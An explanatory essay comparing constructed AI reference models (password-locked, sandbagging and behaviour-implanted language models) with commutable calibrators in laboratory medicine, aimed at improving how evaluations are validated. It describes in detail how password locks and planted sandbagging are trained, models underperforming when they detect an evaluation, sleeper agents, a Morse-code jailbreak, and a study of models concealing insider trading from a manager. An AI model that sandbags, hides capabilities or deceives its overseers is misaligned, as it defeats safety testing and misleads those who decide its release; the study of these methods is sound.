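# Commutability of constructed reference models: do planted locks and behaviours stand in for naturally arising ones?

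## Why do evaluators build AI models with a known hidden capability?

A constructed reference model is an AI model that researchers have trained to have a known hidden capability or behaviour so that they can test evaluation methods on it. Most papers call it a "model organism", after the fruit flies and mice that biologists use to study what they cannot easily study in people. Nearly all of these models are large language models, which take in a text (the prompt) and continue it.

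The methods being tested are used in AI evaluation, which assesses what a model can do and how it tends to behave, usually before a company releases it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers widely use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide when their safety plans take effect. If such a test underestimates a model's capabilities, a dangerous model may be put into use with fewer safeguards than it needs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current methods do not measure capabilities or behaviour reliably.

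### What a low score can mean

Suppose a model solves 20 per cent of the programming problems in a test. It may be unable to solve the others. It may be able to solve many of them, but the test failed to bring the ability out because the instructions were clumsy or the answer format was unfamiliar. Or it may have held back, and would have done far better if nothing in the prompt had suggested a test. Evaluators cannot tell from the score alone which explanation is right.

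*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. In the paper's example of translating single French words, a prompt asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one containing a French–English dictionary is not. A capability that the model possesses is hidden from anyone who does not know a prompt that brings it out, so it can be hidden from an outside auditor but not from the developer. The definition also makes absence very hard to prove, because a single working prompt is enough to show the capability,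 and someone may still find one after a thousand others have failed.

A model can fail to show an ability without anyone intending it. Greenblatt and colleagues mention earlier work in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Holding back is called sandbagging, a term from competitive sport for performing below one's level to gain an advantage later. In the strict sense, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses, sandbagging requires a strategic reason. Taylor and colleagues apply the word to any concealment of true capability, and some of the causes they list involve no strategy on the model's part. A developer may try to delete dangerous knowledge with a shallow method that only suppresses it, or may train a model not to refuse openly and get poor work without warning instead. A developer might also hide a capability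 on purpose, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions.

Evaluators can sometimes detect deliberate underperformance from a model's answers alone. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows an idea from clinical neuropsychology, where some patients feign impairment. On a test with four options per question, someone who knows nothing scores about 25 per cent by guessing. To score far below that, they would have to recognise the right answers and avoid them. This method misses a model that imitates a weaker one, getting the easy questions right and the hard ones plausibly wrong, because its score stays above chance.

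The underlying problem is that sandbagging is hard to measure. It is a shortfall relative to what the model can do, which, as *Propensities Please* (2026) notes, may be unknown. The evaluator can measure how well the model performs, but can't calculate the shortfall without also knowing how well it could perform.

### Why the answer has to be known beforehand

Evaluators have two kinds of method for this problem. In elicitation, they try to bring out a model's full ability, whatever was suppressing it. In detection, they try to determine whether a particular model is underperforming or deceiving. A detector can miss a real case (a false negative) or flag a model that is doing neither (a false positive), and it is of little use if it avoids false negatives only by constantly producing false positives.

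Neither elicitation methods nor detectors can be checked on an ordinary model. If better prompting raises a model's score from 20 to 35 per cent, evaluators can't tell whether 35 per cent is its full ability. Nor can they tell whether a detector's alarm is correct. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) make this argument about deception in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They argue that assessing a detector requires examples that can be confidently labelled deceptive or honest, and that the field lacks them because the label depends on what a model believes and is trying to achieve.

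Natural examples are scarce in neighbouring areas too. Greenblatt and colleagues found only a few known natural elicitation failures, too few for systematic study. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, report a similar shortage of naturally arising models that have relevant information and systematically withhold it from an overseer. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) adds that when misbehaviour occurs naturally, the truth is often unknown and other influences are difficult to control. Evaluators therefore build models with a planted behaviour, so that they know it is there.

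The builder also has to make sure that the innocent models are not hiding a capability, which is hard. In the exercise that Taylor and colleagues ran, one team prepared five models, some of which were designed to underperform, and a second team had to identify those without knowing how any of the models had been made. The rules did not allow an innocent model to score more than five percentage points below the model it came from. The organisers explain that they set this limit because they had no reliable way to verify that a model had really lost an ability, so a badly degraded model might have been sandbagging without anyone intending it.

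### Terms from machine learning

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step to bring the output closer to what the developers want. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller and more specific body of material. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers; in reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and an automatic reward strengthens the good ones. Researchers use fine-tuning to plant underperformance in a model, and evaluators use it to try to remove underperformance by training the model on some correct answers. But fine-tuning can also teach a model a skill it did not have, so a higher score afterwards does not prove that the ability was hidden all along.

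Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes a text. Unlike the weights, they change with every prompt. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect some property, such as whether the model is being deceptive. It is trained on both deceptive and honest examples and learns whatever pattern separates them. In model diffing, researchers compare a fine-tuned model's activations with those of the model it was made from, on the assumption that the differences will show what fine-tuning added. Both techniques require access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators do not always get.

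Papers often summarise a detector's quality with the AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose a detector scores two underperforming models at 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest models at 0.6 and 0.2. It ranks three of the four pairs correctly (only 0.4 against 0.6 is wrong), so the AUROC is 0.75. To decide which models to flag, an evaluator must also set a threshold, and at 0.5 this detector produces one false positive and one false negative. The AUROC can be calculated only if somebody already knows which models are underperforming.

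### What researchers build

The best-known construction is the password-locked model, which performs poorly unless the prompt contains a set string. The password can also be a formatting detail. Taylor and colleagues locked one of their models so that it works at full strength when the prompt indents its list of available tools by two spaces, but underperforms with the usual four. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reinforces the lock with a further round of training that makes the model's internal activations, as well as its answers, differ when the password is missing, on the assumption that such a lock is harder to break.

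Other models carry an implanted behaviour or belief. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models around 14 behaviours, among them flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour in two ways. One method trained the model on 6,000 conversations, half showing the behaviour and half ordinary. The other, synthetic document fine-tuning, used no demonstrations. It trained the model on 40,000 invented documents reporting how evaluators observed the behaviour in a fictitious model, and the researchers then prompted it to answer as that model. They combined each behaviour and planting method with each of two kinds of training against confessing, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

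Evaluators can also use invented documents to plant a belief in a model. The documents describe a world in which some false statement is true. The known answer is less certain in this case, because, as Smith and colleagues point out, evaluators cannot assume that the model now believes the statement, and they can check only with the same imperfect methods they would use on any other model.

Evaluators also make models sandbag. The easiest way is to instruct the model to do so, which requires no training. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a typical set-up, in which evaluators measure the model's normal score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, then tell it to hit a particular lower accuracy and compare the two scores. This is a constructed condition rather than a constructed model, since the weights don't change, but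 papers regularly use it alongside trained cases. For example, *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) includes both an instructed and a password-locked version of each of three base models. Training can also produce sandbagging without a password. One of the models in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) learned through reinforcement learning to underperform when the prompt contains a sign of an evaluation. Finke and colleagues trained theirs to stay silent only about the kinds of flaws in computer code that a weaker overseer would probably miss.

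These constructions are not sharply distinct. Many papers call a password-locked model a model of sandbagging, though it has no strategy in any obvious sense.

### How to make a password lock

The programming lock of Greenblatt and colleagues shows the procedure. They started with Deepseek-7B-Coder, which is good at writing code, and Pythia-1B, a small model that is bad at it. They also had 3,837 programming problems that GPT-4, a much stronger model, could solve. They divided the problems into separate sets for training the weak model, making the lock, trying to break it and taking the final measurement, so that they would not test the locked model on problems it had trained on.

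They first needed good and bad answers. For the good ones, they fine-tuned a copy of the Deepseek model on solutions by GPT-4. For the bad ones, they fine-tuned Pythia-1B to imitate the improved Deepseek model, because without this training Pythia-1B often made no meaningful attempt at the task. Afterwards it made real attempts, most of them wrong.

From these answers they put together the training set for the lock. If *x* is a problem, the set contains two sorts of pair:

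- (*x*, answer of the weak model)
- (password + *x* + password, answer of the strong model)

The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. If the other prompts had all lacked a password, the model might have learned to answer well whenever any sentence surrounded the problem. The researchers therefore put a wrong password in 80 per cent of the prompts paired with weak answers, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", the opening moves of a chess game or a string of random characters. The other 20 per cent had no password. This trained the model to answer well only when it saw the correct sentence.

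They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original Deepseek model on the whole mixture for eight passes. The training corrected the model only on the answers, not on the prompts. The resulting model uses a single set of weights to write code like the strong model when the password is present and like Pythia-1B when it is absent.

Researchers use a password so that they can run the same test with and without it. If the model scores 80 per cent with the password and 20 per cent without, it has an ability that it fails to show when the password is missing. Taylor and colleagues made this a formal condition for their own locked models. The two scores had to differ by at least ten percentage points on at least one test, the difference had to be statistically significant, and the password could not contain any hint about how to solve the task. In one of their examples, a locked model is asked how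 many musical instruments there are in a list that includes a clarinet, five trombones and a couch. With the password, it correctly counts 11. Without the password, it answers 8, and nothing about the answer looks like sabotage. It counts the trombones as one item and includes the four chairs after remarking that they are not instruments.

The evaluator receives the model without the password, because having it would make elicitation unnecessary. Suppose an elicitation method raises the score from 20 to 65 per cent. Since the ceiling is known to be 80 per cent, the method has recovered 45 of the 60 missing points, or three quarters. On an ordinary model, nobody could tell what share the same rise had recovered, because the ceiling would be unknown.

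How informative that figure is about the method depends on the quality of the lock. Finke and colleagues point out that if a few turns of ordinary prompting unlock the hidden ability, success is weak evidence that the method would work on a more capable model. They add that if the training damaged the ability it was supposed to hide, failure is no evidence against the method, since there was nothing left to find.

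### From the built case to the unbuilt one

Even with a perfect lock, recovering the hidden ability shows only that the method works on a model locked in this way. Evaluators want to use the method on naturally arising cases, where ordinary training or use produced underperformance or misbehaviour that nobody was aiming for, and those cases may differ in ways that matter. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that a password-locked model can rely on one simple rule, whereas a natural failure may depend on the context in far more complicated ways. Smith and colleagues similarly question whether a model trained to misbehave when it meets a trigger phrase is being deceptive or is closer to an opossum that plays dead by instinct.

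Methods that work on built models may still carry over to natural cases, and Smith and colleagues do not claim that they will fail to. They object that nobody can currently test whether a detector works on the cases it is meant for, and that a developer needs such evidence before taking a costly step like halting a release. Researchers build models because they lack natural cases with known answers, but without those cases they cannot easily check whether the built models are good substitutes.

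Medical laboratories have a similar problem when they check their instruments with manufactured samples. These samples need a property called commutability, which means that the results of two measurement procedures are related in the same way for the manufactured samples as for samples from real patients.

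## What does commutability mean in laboratory medicine, and how is it tested?

When a medical laboratory measures a hormone or a virus in a patient's blood, its instrument produces a signal, such as the brightness of a chemical reaction. To convert the signal into a concentration, the laboratory needs a calibrator, a sample whose concentration is known. If all manufacturers calibrate their tests (assays) to the same reference material, a patient should get the same result from any of them, and doctors can use the same threshold for treatment everywhere. Organisers of external quality assessment also use manufactured samples, sending the same sample to many laboratories and comparing each result with the correct value.

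One patient cannot supply enough blood for either purpose, and fresh blood does not keep long enough. Producers therefore pool blood from several donors, add more of the substance being measured, and preserve or freeze-dry the product. They then need to know whether assays respond to it as they do to a patient's blood.

### From enzymes to reference materials in general

The term dates from 1973, when Fasce and colleagues applied it to enzymes. An enzyme assay measures how fast an enzyme works under that assay's conditions, so two sound assays can give different results for the same serum (the liquid part of clotted blood). Fasce and colleagues called an enzyme material commutable if its activity changed from one assay to another much as the activity of the same enzyme in human serum did (Braga and Panteghini, 2019, *Commutability of reference and control materials*). Later authors extended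 the idea to all reference materials. The term spread slowly. A standard textbook of clinical chemistry first mentioned commutability in its fourth edition, in 2006, and fewer than ten papers a year used the word until the 2010s.

The current definition comes from the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, and *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 1* (Miller, Schimmel and colleagues, 2018) applies it to medical laboratories. A reference material is commutable for two measurement procedures if the relation between their results is about the same on the material as on patient samples, even if the procedures disagree with each other. For example, if procedure *y* reads on average 10 per cent higher than procedure *x* on patient samples, it should also read about 10 per cent higher on the material.

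A material is therefore commutable only for a given pair of procedures, and one that works for one pair may fail for another. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025) stress this dependence on the pair in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration, trueness verification*. Commutability also depends on the substance being measured. Braga and Panteghini describe a serum material that manufacturers worldwide use to calibrate tests for several proteins. Researchers confirmed that it was commutable for albumin and immunoglobulin A, but two independent studies found that it was not commutable for ceruloplasmin, a protein that carries copper.

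### Why a processed sample can read differently

The matrix is everything in a sample other than the substance being measured. A matrix effect occurs when the matrix changes an assay's reading without any change in the amount of that substance. Braga and Panteghini list cloudiness, acidity, abnormal viscosity, freeze-drying, and added preservatives or stabilisers among the causes. They consider materials made from cattle serum or plain water very likely to be non-commutable.

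Processing can also alter the substance itself. Linsinger and colleagues give the example of a protein measured in two ways. A routine immunoassay uses antibodies that bind to one part of the folded protein. A slower reference method cuts the protein up and counts one characteristic fragment by mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass. If freeze-drying deforms the protein, the antibodies may bind less well, while the fragment count stays the same. The two methods then give different results for the processed material, even if their results match for every patient sample.

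The problem also occurs outside medicine. Linsinger and colleagues mention a laboratory that had calibrated its own method with other types of hard coal. When it measured a certified sample of hard coal, its result differed from that of the international standard method.

### What a non-commutable calibrator does to patients' results

The numbers in this example are invented. Two assays, A and B, give the same results on patient samples. A manufacturer produces a freeze-dried calibrator with a true concentration of 100 units. Assay A measures it as 100, but an additive in the calibrator strengthens assay B's signal, so assay B measures it as 115.

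The makers of assay B conclude that it reads 15 per cent too high, so they recalibrate it by multiplying every result by 100/115, or about 0.87. Both assays now give the correct value of 100 for the calibrator. But patient samples do not contain the additive, and assay B had been measuring them correctly, so its patient results are now about 13 per cent too low. For a patient with a concentration of 200, both assays gave 200 before the recalibration, but assay B now gives 174. If doctors start treatment at 180, this patient will be treated only if the hospital uses assay A.

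In a similar case, according to Braga and Panteghini, the makers of 16 commercial assays for thyroid-stimulating hormone all claimed that their results were traceable to the same World Health Organization (WHO) standard. Yet the results on 40 patient samples varied by 35 per cent, which could be attributed to the standard's lack of commutability.

Calibrating to a commutable standard can greatly improve agreement between measurement procedures. *Assessment of WHO 07/202 reference material and human serum pools for commutability* reports that a WHO material for soluble transferrin receptor, a protein found in blood, was commutable for all six procedures tested. Results for the same patient sample differed between procedures by 1.6 to 8.1 milligrams per litre before the manufacturers calibrated to the material, and by 0.5 to 2.0 afterwards.

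### The older test

Both common tests of commutability compare the reference material with real patient samples. The older one comes from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute. Researchers use both measurement procedures to measure the material and about 20 patient samples that cover the relevant range of concentrations. They plot one procedure's results against the other's and fit a regression line through the patient samples. Around the line they draw a 95 per cent prediction interval, the band in which a further patient sample would fall 95 times out of 100. If the material falls inside the band, they call it commutable.

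The main weakness is that the band widens as the patient results scatter more, so less precise assays make it easier for a material to count as commutable. The invented calibrator is 15 units off. If the differences between the two assays on patient samples have a standard deviation of 6 units, the band extends about 13 units on either side of the line and the calibrator fails. If the assays are less precise and the standard deviation is 10 units, the band extends about 21 units on either side and the same calibrator passes.

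Nilsson, Budd and colleagues (2018), in *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 2*, raise two further objections. The test checks whether the material could belong to the same population as the patient samples, and failing to rule this out does not prove that it does. The test also does not account for uncertainty in the material's position. A material whose true bias lies exactly at the edge of the band has about a 50 per cent chance of landing inside it.

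### The difference-in-bias test

Nilsson and colleagues wrote for a working group of the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (IFCC), which set out to replace this test. Their method estimates how far the material departs from the patient samples and compares that distance with a limit based on medical need. In this context, bias means the systematic difference between the two procedures:

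- *B*(material) = *y* − *x*, measured on the reference material
- *B*(patients) = the average of *y* − *x* over patient samples of similar concentration
- *d* = *B*(material) − *B*(patients)

If *d* is zero, the material behaves exactly like the average patient sample. Since both biases are estimates, *d* has an uncertainty, *u*(*d*) = √[*u*(*B*material)² + *u*(*B*patients)²]. The researchers multiply *u*(*d*) by 1.9 to get an expanded uncertainty *U*, and they chose this factor to keep the risk of accepting a material just outside the limit to about 5 per cent.

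The limit, called the commutability criterion *C*, is the largest difference acceptable for the intended use. For a calibrator, *C* may be the largest bias that doctors can tolerate in patients' results. The criterion can be looser for a control sample, which only checks a laboratory's performance. Researchers set the criterion before the experiment and apply the same one to every pair of procedures, however precise the procedures are.

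To continue the invented example, suppose that researchers measure 36 patient samples on assays A and B. The average difference is zero and the standard deviation is 6, so the uncertainty of the average is 6/√36 = 1. They measure the calibrator at six points in the run, with a standard deviation of 3 on each assay, which gives an uncertainty of √[(3² + 3²)/6] = √3. Combining the two gives *u*(*d*) = √(1 + 3) = 2, and *U* = 3.8. With a criterion of 8 units, there are three possible verdicts:

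- **Commutable**, if the whole interval *d* ± *U* lies within ±*C*. A material with *d* = 2 passes, because its interval runs from −1.8 to 5.8.
- **Non-commutable**, if the whole interval lies outside ±*C*. The calibrator has *d* = 15 and an interval from 11.2 to 18.8, so it fails.
- **Inconclusive**, if the interval lies partly inside and partly outside. A material with *d* = 6 could have a true difference anywhere from 2.2 to 9.8.

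With this method, imprecise assays widen the interval and make a material harder to accept. Nilsson and colleagues recommend using at least 30 patient samples, preferably each measured three times, and measuring the material at five or more points in the run. They also recommend that *U* be less than half of *C*.

The two tests can give different results on the same data. In *Comparability of thyroid-stimulating hormone immunoassays using fresh frozen human sera*, control materials were commutable for three of seven pairs of assays by the older test and for five by the IFCC method.

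Commutability tests are often inconclusive when the criterion is strict. Linsinger and colleagues tested three freeze-dried blood materials with certified concentrations of metals such as lead and mercury. They compared a method that dissolves the blood in acid, the type that produced most of the certified values, with two quicker methods that hospitals use routinely. They measured 42 clinical samples and six samples of each material, and based their criterion on the errors that quality assessment schemes tolerate. Most of the results were inconclusive. For lead in one material, they calculated that a clear result would have required more than 80,000 samples of the material. They then widened the criterion until the materials passed, and showed that the added uncertainty was small enough for practical use. IFCC guidance allows this, but passing a limit chosen after seeing the results is weaker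 evidence than passing one fixed beforehand.

### Choosing the patient samples

Both methods use patient samples as the standard of comparison, so the result depends on which samples the researchers choose. Miller and colleagues advise excluding samples known to contain interfering substances or unusual forms of the molecule. They also recommend checking beforehand that each procedure is selective, meaning that it measures only the intended substance. Otherwise, researchers could attribute a procedure's faults to the reference material.

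Sometimes the difference between the procedures' results is not the same for two groups of patients, such as healthy and diseased donors. An average over both groups would misstate the difference for each, so Nilsson and colleagues recommend testing commutability separately in each group. They also reject extrapolating from a curve fitted to samples at other concentrations when there are few or no patient samples near the material's concentration. Linsinger and colleagues could not judge commutability for chromium in their lowest-concentration material because all of their clinical samples contained more chromium.

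A sample taken from a person can also fail to be commutable. *Exploring the standardization of human nasal antibody measurements* used the older test to compare several candidate standards with 30 nasal swabs. Human serum at its higher concentration fell well outside the prediction interval, so it was a poor stand-in for nasal samples.

### The cytomegalovirus standard

Cytomegalovirus is a herpesvirus that more than half of adults carry by age 40, usually without symptoms. It can reactivate and cause serious illness in transplant patients, whose immune systems are weakened. Doctors therefore monitor the amount of viral DNA in these patients' blood and may start treatment when it passes a threshold. Laboratories measure this amount with PCR, which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect.

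Until 2010, different commercial assays reported results in units that could not be compared. WHO then introduced an international standard made of whole virus, grown in cell culture and freeze-dried. Laboratories dissolve it and dilute it in the type of sample they test, either whole blood or plasma (blood without its cells).

In *Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices* (2016), Jones, Webb and colleagues tested whether the standard gives the same result in whole blood as in plasma. Most of them worked for Abbott, which made the assay they used. Diluted to the same strength, the standard measured 3.92 in plasma but 3.50 in whole blood, on a logarithmic scale where one unit is a tenfold difference. Because the assay extracts DNA from the two sample types by different procedures, the researchers also ran the plasma dilution through the whole-blood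 procedure. It measured 3.91, so the extraction procedure did not cause the difference.

To test whether virus from patients would also give lower readings in whole blood, the researchers diluted plasma samples from 20 infected patients fifty-fold in both plasma and whole blood and repeated the comparison. The patient samples gave almost the same reading in both. The standard again read 0.3 to 0.4 lower in whole blood, which put it outside the 95 per cent prediction interval. When the researchers diluted the standard in plasma and ran it through both extraction procedures, it fell inside the interval.

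A difference of 0.4 on this scale is a factor of about 2.5. If Abbott had calibrated its whole-blood test with the standard diluted in whole blood, the test would have reported about 2.5 times too much virus in every patient. Abbott instead calibrated both tests with the plasma dilution. Jones and colleagues could not explain the effect, but it did not occur with another reference material, which contained purified viral DNA instead of whole virus. Their patient samples were also limited, because some of the viral DNA in an infected person's whole blood is inside the cells, and plasma diluted in somebody else's blood does not reproduce this.

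Nine years later, *Inter-laboratory variability in cytomegalovirus DNA quantification* (Boutolleau, L'Honneur and colleagues, 2025) compared seven commercial systems and suggested a more general reason why cultured virus is a poor substitute. They sent seven laboratories the same panel of plasma samples, including 30 patient samples that contained the virus, several dilutions of the WHO standard, and a commercial standard also made from cultured virus. Because no perfect method exists, they compared each system with the average of all seven. For five systems, the deviation from this average differed significantly between patient samples and the standards.

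Cultured virus consists mostly of intact particles with complete DNA, but most viral DNA in patients' plasma circulates as fragments, typically shorter than 300 base pairs (the units of DNA length). PCR can copy its target only from a fragment that contains all of it, so an assay with a long target misses many fragments that an assay with a short target detects. Both assays find the target in intact virus. Consistent with this, the systems with the shortest target, 75 base pairs, gave the highest readings on patients' samples. Systems also differ in how well they extract short fragments.

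When the researchers recalculated all results with the WHO standard as the calibrator, the spread between the seven systems' results for the standard itself fell from 1.18 to 0.38 log units. For patient samples, the median spread fell only from 1.02 to 0.86 log units, or from about a tenfold difference between systems to about a sevenfold one. Agreement on the standard was therefore a poor guide to agreement on patient samples. Some of the researchers work for Bio-Rad, which makes the commercial standard, but they argue that neither standard adequately resembles the virus in patients' blood.

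### When a control sample hides an error

In external quality assessment, a non-commutable sample can make an inaccurate assay look accurate. Vierbaum, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) studied this in a German scheme for testosterone, progesterone and estradiol (*Using native human sera to assess the suitability of external quality assessment*). The scheme's usual control samples are pooled human serum with added hormones, stabilisers and a preservative. In three surveys during 2020 and 2021, the organisers also sent out fresh serum pools with no additives. They shipped these unfrozen within 50 hours of donation, and the laboratories had three days to measure them. A mass spectrometry reference method provided the correct values.

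For testosterone, one Siemens assay came within 3.6 per cent of the correct value on the processed samples but read 28.4 per cent too low on fresh serum. A laboratory using it would have scored very well in the quality scheme while substantially underestimating its patients' testosterone. In the same scheme, a bioMérieux assay read about 24 per cent too low on both kinds of sample in 2020, so the processed samples had correctly revealed a fault in the assay.

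The researchers compared processed and fresh samples for 19 combinations of hormone and assay. In nine of them, the difference exceeded the criterion (15 per cent for testosterone, 20 per cent for the other two hormones) in at least one survey. After accounting for how much each assay's results varied on fresh serum, they judged the processed samples very likely non-commutable for two combinations and the evidence inconclusive for four. They had only five or six fresh pools per hormone. One of the two likely non-commutable results, for progesterone on a Beckman assay, exceeded the criterion in only one of three surveys. The testosterone result is stronger because the difference was about the same in both surveys that measured it.

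### Correcting for a non-commutable material

A laboratory with no commutable material for its assay can still use a non-commutable one if it corrects for the difference. Miller, Budd and colleagues explain how in *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Correction of Bias Caused by Noncommutability* (2020). In the invented example, assay B measures the calibrator as 115 units although it contains 100. The makers of assay B can assign the calibrator a value of 115 for use with their assay alone. Calibrating with that value then leaves patients' results unchanged.

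The correction applies only to the procedure researchers derived it for. If a third assay measures the same calibrator as 90, a value of 115 would make its patient results about 28 per cent too high. Researchers also have to validate the correction and include its uncertainty in the calibration. They can estimate the size of the correction only by measuring real patient samples alongside the material, so they still need to do the commutability study. The correction remains valid only while the material is stable and the procedure does not change in any important way, and researchers need to check both periodically. For these reasons, the IFCC group recommends using a commutable material whenever one is available.

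In *Recommendations for assessing commutability of a replacement batch of a secondary calibrator* (2025), Deprez, Johansen and colleagues warn that a new batch of a commutable material may not be commutable, even if it is made by a similar process, because donors and manufacturing conditions vary. They allow a shorter test that compares the new batch with the original, with at least three patient samples included in case the original has changed over time. Each later batch must also be compared with the original, not just with its predecessor, because several small, acceptable differences could add up to a large one.

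A finding that a material is commutable does not automatically apply to new assays either. *Demonstrating commutability of an existing certified reference material* (Miller, Deprez and colleagues, 2026) describes how to test an established material with an assay that the original study did not include. The test compares the new assay with one for which the material has already proved commutable. The material must meet the commutability criterion for this pair before laboratories can use it to calibrate the new assay.

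## What would commutability mean for a constructed AI model?

A constructed reference model corresponds to the laboratory's freeze-dried calibrator, and naturally arising cases correspond to patients' blood. The two assays can be any two ways of measuring a model, such as its score with a good prompt and its score after evaluators have fine-tuned it on correct answers. The constructed model is commutable for these two procedures if the relationship between their results is roughly the same for it as for models whose underperformance arose naturally.

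| Laboratory medicine | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Reference material | Constructed reference model, such as a password-locked model |
| Patient samples | Naturally arising cases |
| Two measurement procedures | Prompted score and fine-tuned score, or two detectors |
| Substance being measured | Ability that the model has but does not show |
| Matrix | Everything else about the model, including side effects of the planting method |
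| Bias between procedures | Fine-tuned score minus prompted score |
| Commutability criterion | Largest difference that would not change a decision, such as whether to release the model |

AI researchers do not appear to use the word "commutability" in this sense, so the table extends a medical term to AI models. Medical researchers already apply the word to artificial samples that imitate a disease. For example, *Next-generation MRD assays* (2023), an article on blood tests for traces of cancer, describes its own artificial plasma samples as highly commutable.

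AI researchers have raised the same underlying worry under other names. *Testbed evals*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses TrojAI, a benchmark of models with planted triggers. Some methods do well on it by searching for simple trigger patterns, which works because most of the benchmark's triggers happen to be simple. The essay recommends varying test models in every respect irrelevant to what they stand for.

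Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) come closest to a commutability check in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. They point out that researchers who work with constructed models implicitly assume that these models represent deployed ones. They propose checking that a constructed model reliably shows the planted behaviour, keeps the knowledge and conversational ability of the model it came from, and shows no obvious marks of the training in its reasoning or activations. All 11 earlier works they reviewed reported how often the planted behaviour appeared, but three reported none of the other measures.

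These checks compare the constructed model with its base model, which does not have the behaviour. In medical terms, they compare the calibrator with blood from a healthy person. They can reveal a matrix effect, but a constructed model could pass them all and still respond to fine-tuning differently from a naturally underperforming model.

Matrix effects do occur in constructed models. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined the AuditBench models trained on invented documents about a fictitious model called PRISM-4. When the models' instructions did not mention PRISM-4, 15.2 per cent of 18,584 responses still named it or its fictitious developer. These mentions give an auditor a clue that a naturally misbehaving model would not provide. Commenters disputed much of the post's other evidence of damage.

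### What counts as naturally arising

Patients' blood occurs naturally, but people make every language model. *On model organisms*, a post by a researcher at Arcadia, therefore questions whether any language model is "naturally occurring". One of its examples is that Chinese laboratories deliberately restrict what their models say about some subjects. Francis Rhys Ward's *Three types of model organism* uses "natural" for cases where researchers alter a realistic training process and observe what follows. One such case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it misbehave in many unrelated situations.

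For commutability, a behaviour arises naturally if no part of the training targeted it. By this standard the gagged models are planted cases, although no evaluator built them. A model whose developer hides a capability to get past a regulator is also a planted case, and a password lock may well be a good stand-in for it, since both come from training aimed at concealment. The broad misbehaviour in emergent misalignment arises naturally, even when researchers repeat the experiment knowing what will happen, because the training targets only the narrow behaviour.

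Researchers must also decide which natural cases to represent. Arcadia Alignment describes a constructed model as a deliberate sample from the class of all models with some property, including models that do not exist yet. For hidden capabilities, this class is very mixed because a low score can have at least five causes.

**Ordinary under-elicitation** occurs when a test fails to bring out an ability that nothing in the model suppresses. It can be hard to distinguish from a real gap in ability, since some models explain a concept correctly in one test and fail to apply it in a simpler one.

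**Refusal** leaves the ability intact, and the evaluator can usually see it because the model declines openly. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda, mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system was released.

**Failed unlearning** hides knowledge by accident, when a developer's training to delete it leaves some behind. Prompts may not elicit this knowledge even where a little fine-tuning would restore it.

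**Prompted underperformance** lasts only as long as the instruction that causes it. It counts as natural when the instruction has another purpose, for example when a company tells its customer service model to keep all answers short and simple.

**Strategic sandbagging** is sandbagging in the strict sense. The survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) suggests three signs that a falsehood is strategic rather than an error: it becomes more likely as the benefit to the model grows, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the recipient does. Evaluators could look for the same signs in low scores.

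Evaluators would have to test commutability separately for each kind of underperformance, as laboratories do for healthy and diseased donors, because fine-tuning might improve performance a lot after failed unlearning and very little after ordinary under-elicitation. A password-locked model could be commutable with one kind of underperformance but useless as a stand-in for another.

### Where the objective came from

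A deception can also be partly natural and partly planted. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) separates the ability to deceive, which can appear as models grow, from the objective or strategy behind a particular deception, which somebody may have supplied. The paper states that "emergent capability is not evidence of emergent provenance". The AuditBench models are clear cases of supplied behaviour, as are "sleeper agents", which researchers trained to misbehave when triggered and which continued to do so after safety training.

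Shkolnikov tested how much a model's preference for concealment depends on what the experimenter supplies. Two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, played an automated trader that had used inside information. In one condition, the prompt supplied an objective (keep the gains) and a reason to conceal the source (compliance staff would reverse the trade). In another, it also supplied the tactic of telling the manager that the trade came from public analysis. Adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 percentage points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. The increase was about 36 points for Gemma and 29 for Qwen when the models could reason before answering and their reasoning was cut off before it stated an answer.

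A model that has been given a strategy is a doubtful substitute for one that has only a motive. The evidence is one preprint by an independent researcher, and it concerns prompts rather than password locks. But a password lock goes further than the prompt that supplied a tactic, because its training specifies the poor answers themselves and the model needs no motive to give them.

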